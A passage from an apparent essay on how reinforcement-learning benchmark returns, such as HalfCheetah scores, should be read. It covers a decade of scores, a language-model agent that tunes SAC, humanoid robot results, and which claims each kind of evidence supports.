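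Castro recommends tuning on one set of games, evaluating on another and analysing the results game by game. He also asks researchers to describe the environment exactly. For instance, popular software libraries differ on whether losing a life ends an episode, and this alone can change the scores a lot. Early termination in Hopper is a similar detail.

An engineer who has to choose an algorithm now may still want a ranking. An explanation that holds in a maze may also fail on a humanoid, so Jordan and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks in checking that an idea works outside a carefully controlled experiment. That is a weaker claim than a ranking and needs fewer seeds.

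### HalfCheetah scores over a decade

Past HalfCheetah scores show what rankings by return have left unclear. The speeds below assume the usual 1,000-step episodes and allow for the unknown control cost. Mania and colleagues took the 2017 figure, a target, from a paper by Aravind Rajeswaran and co-authors. The 2023 figures are from the open-loop study by Raffin and co-authors.

| Year | Result | Return | Average speed |
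|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Target return for comparing algorithms | 3,430 | 3.4–4.0 m/s |
| 2018 | Best linear policy from random search | 6,722 | 6.7–7.3 m/s |
| 2018 | SAC, as listed by Mania and colleagues | about 11,500 | 11.5–12.1 m/s |
| 2021 | Tuned PETS, running | about 10,000 | 10.0–10.6 m/s |
| 2021 | Tuned PETS, cartwheeling | about 50,000 | 50.0–50.6 m/s |
| 2023 | SAC after a million steps | 10,538 | 10.5–11.1 m/s |
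| 2023 | DDPG after a million steps | 11,267 | 11.3–11.9 m/s |
| 2026 | SAC tuned by a language-model agent, ten minutes of training | 7,622 | 7.6–8.2 m/s |

The results in the table differ in training budget, amount of tuning and software version, so they aren't successive records. The return more than tripled between the 2017 target and SAC's result a year later, which looks like rapid progress under the optimizer reading. But DDPG dates from 2016, and in 2023 it earned more on HalfCheetah than SAC did, so at least some of the rise may come from better settings and code, which help old algorithms too.

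In the same 2023 experiments, however, the newer algorithm, SAC, scored far higher than DDPG on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its advantage was that it worked on more tasks, which results from HalfCheetah alone could not show.

Dorner's measure fixes the return and counts the steps needed to reach it. If that count halved every nine months, it would fall roughly a hundredfold in five years. This is a clearer claim about optimizers than a rising maximum return because it specifies the amount of data. The count still depends on how much tuning preceded the published run.

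If the benchmark is read as a test of controllers, the table shows that simulated cheetahs got faster. Every return from 2018 onwards exceeds the completion threshold of 4,800, so the later gains add nothing by that standard. The scores also don't measure whether a cheetah running at 11 metres per second copes better with a shove than one running at 4. The faster cheetah may well cope worse, because maximizing speed doesn't reward leaving a margin for disturbances that never occur.

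### Language models that tune the cheetah

In 2026, language-model agents took over some of the work of raising these scores. The agent in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* reads a training script, edits it, runs it and decides what to try next. For HalfCheetah, it started with SAC and had ten minutes of training time per experiment. It recorded a rise from 3,512 to 7,622 points, which corresponds to an increase in speed from about 4 to about 8 metres per second.

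A wider network brought the return to 5,000. Several smaller changes, including a different loss function for the network that predicts future reward, took it to 6,242. The largest late gain came from letting the policy explore more at the start and act more randomly. In a test also recorded in the notes, TD3, a rival of SAC, reached 7,487. Switching between the two algorithms changed the return by 135 points, while the whole search added 4,110.

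The notes show the best result of a search, not a typical one. The agent averaged 5,267 over three independent runs, compared with 1,537 for the untuned script. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 3,986 with the same language model, training script and total time. The researchers attribute the gap to their software, which shows the model the best result, recent experiments and past lessons at every turn.

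This is a fairly well-controlled comparison of two ways to organize a search. It also shows how much "the optimizer" can include. The 7,622 points came from SAC, the language model, the software around it and dozens of failed experiments, so a paper that credited SAC alone would make SAC look better than it is. Claims about the agent are also limited, because it tuned and scored the script on the same task, and the notes on HalfCheetah record settings and returns but not how the cheetah moved.

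Such agents could make comparisons fairer, because a researcher can give every algorithm the same agent and number of hours. They could also make unequal tuning much easier, since trying another 50 settings would still take computing time but would no longer require a researcher's patience.

### Walking on hardware beside return

Some humanoid researchers now report what happened on a robot alongside the learning curves. *FLASHSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of SAC with larger networks and far fewer updates, only two for every 1,024 new steps of experience. In tests on more than 60 tasks in ten simulators, it performed about as well as PPO on tasks with few joints, such as four-legged walking, and much better on humanoids and robot hands. It also got a real Unitree G1 humanoid to walk after minutes of training, while PPO needed hours.

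The range of tasks comes much closer to what Voelcker and colleagues ask for than any result on a single hopper, and it shows where the advantage is small. The robot results add evidence about the controller. Together they support a claim about how long an algorithm needs to produce a policy that walks on a particular machine, which interests both people testing optimizers and people testing controllers. A policy that cartwheels could do well on that measure only if the robot could perform the cartwheel.

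Seo and colleagues mark the points on their learning curves where they saved the policies for the robots, so a reader can see which simulated score went with a working controller. They trained walking in 15 minutes on a single graphics card. On a real G1, policies trained to imitate human movement completed several motions, including a dance of more than two minutes.

Completed motions show that a controller can work, but not how often it fails. To compare algorithms, readers would need the number of attempts and falls for each, and preferably speeds measured on the robot. Measured speeds exposed the neural network's failure on the spring-legged robot. A hardware result also depends on the whole training setup. Kim and colleagues have good evidence that their method trains a G1 faster than PPO does, but a different reward or less variation in the simulated physics might change the comparison.

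### Which claims a return supports

A return on its own shows only that a policy earned that many points in that version of the task, and stronger claims need more evidence.

| Claim | What a researcher has to report |
|---|---|
| This policy earned this return | The exact version of the environment and the number of test episodes |
| A finds better policies than B on this task | All runs over enough seeds, with equal budgets for training and tuning |
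| A is better at learning locomotion | New training runs on tasks that played no part in the tuning, with separate results for each |
| A new component caused the gain | The same algorithm without the component, tuned just as hard |
| The trained controller is competent | The unchanged policy under pushes and on altered floors or bodies, or trials on a robot with counts of failures |

PETS's 50,000 points easily support the first claim. With the reruns, they also support the claim that tuning can raise PETS's return on HalfCheetah far beyond what an expert achieved. They don't support the claim that the tuned version is better at learning locomotion, because the settings didn't carry over to other tasks.

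Testing the controller often takes the least computation of these additions. Running a trained HalfCheetah policy for 100 episodes with random pushes takes 100,000 simulated steps, a tenth as many as a training run of a million steps. Going from five seeds to 100 multiplies the computation needed for training by 20.
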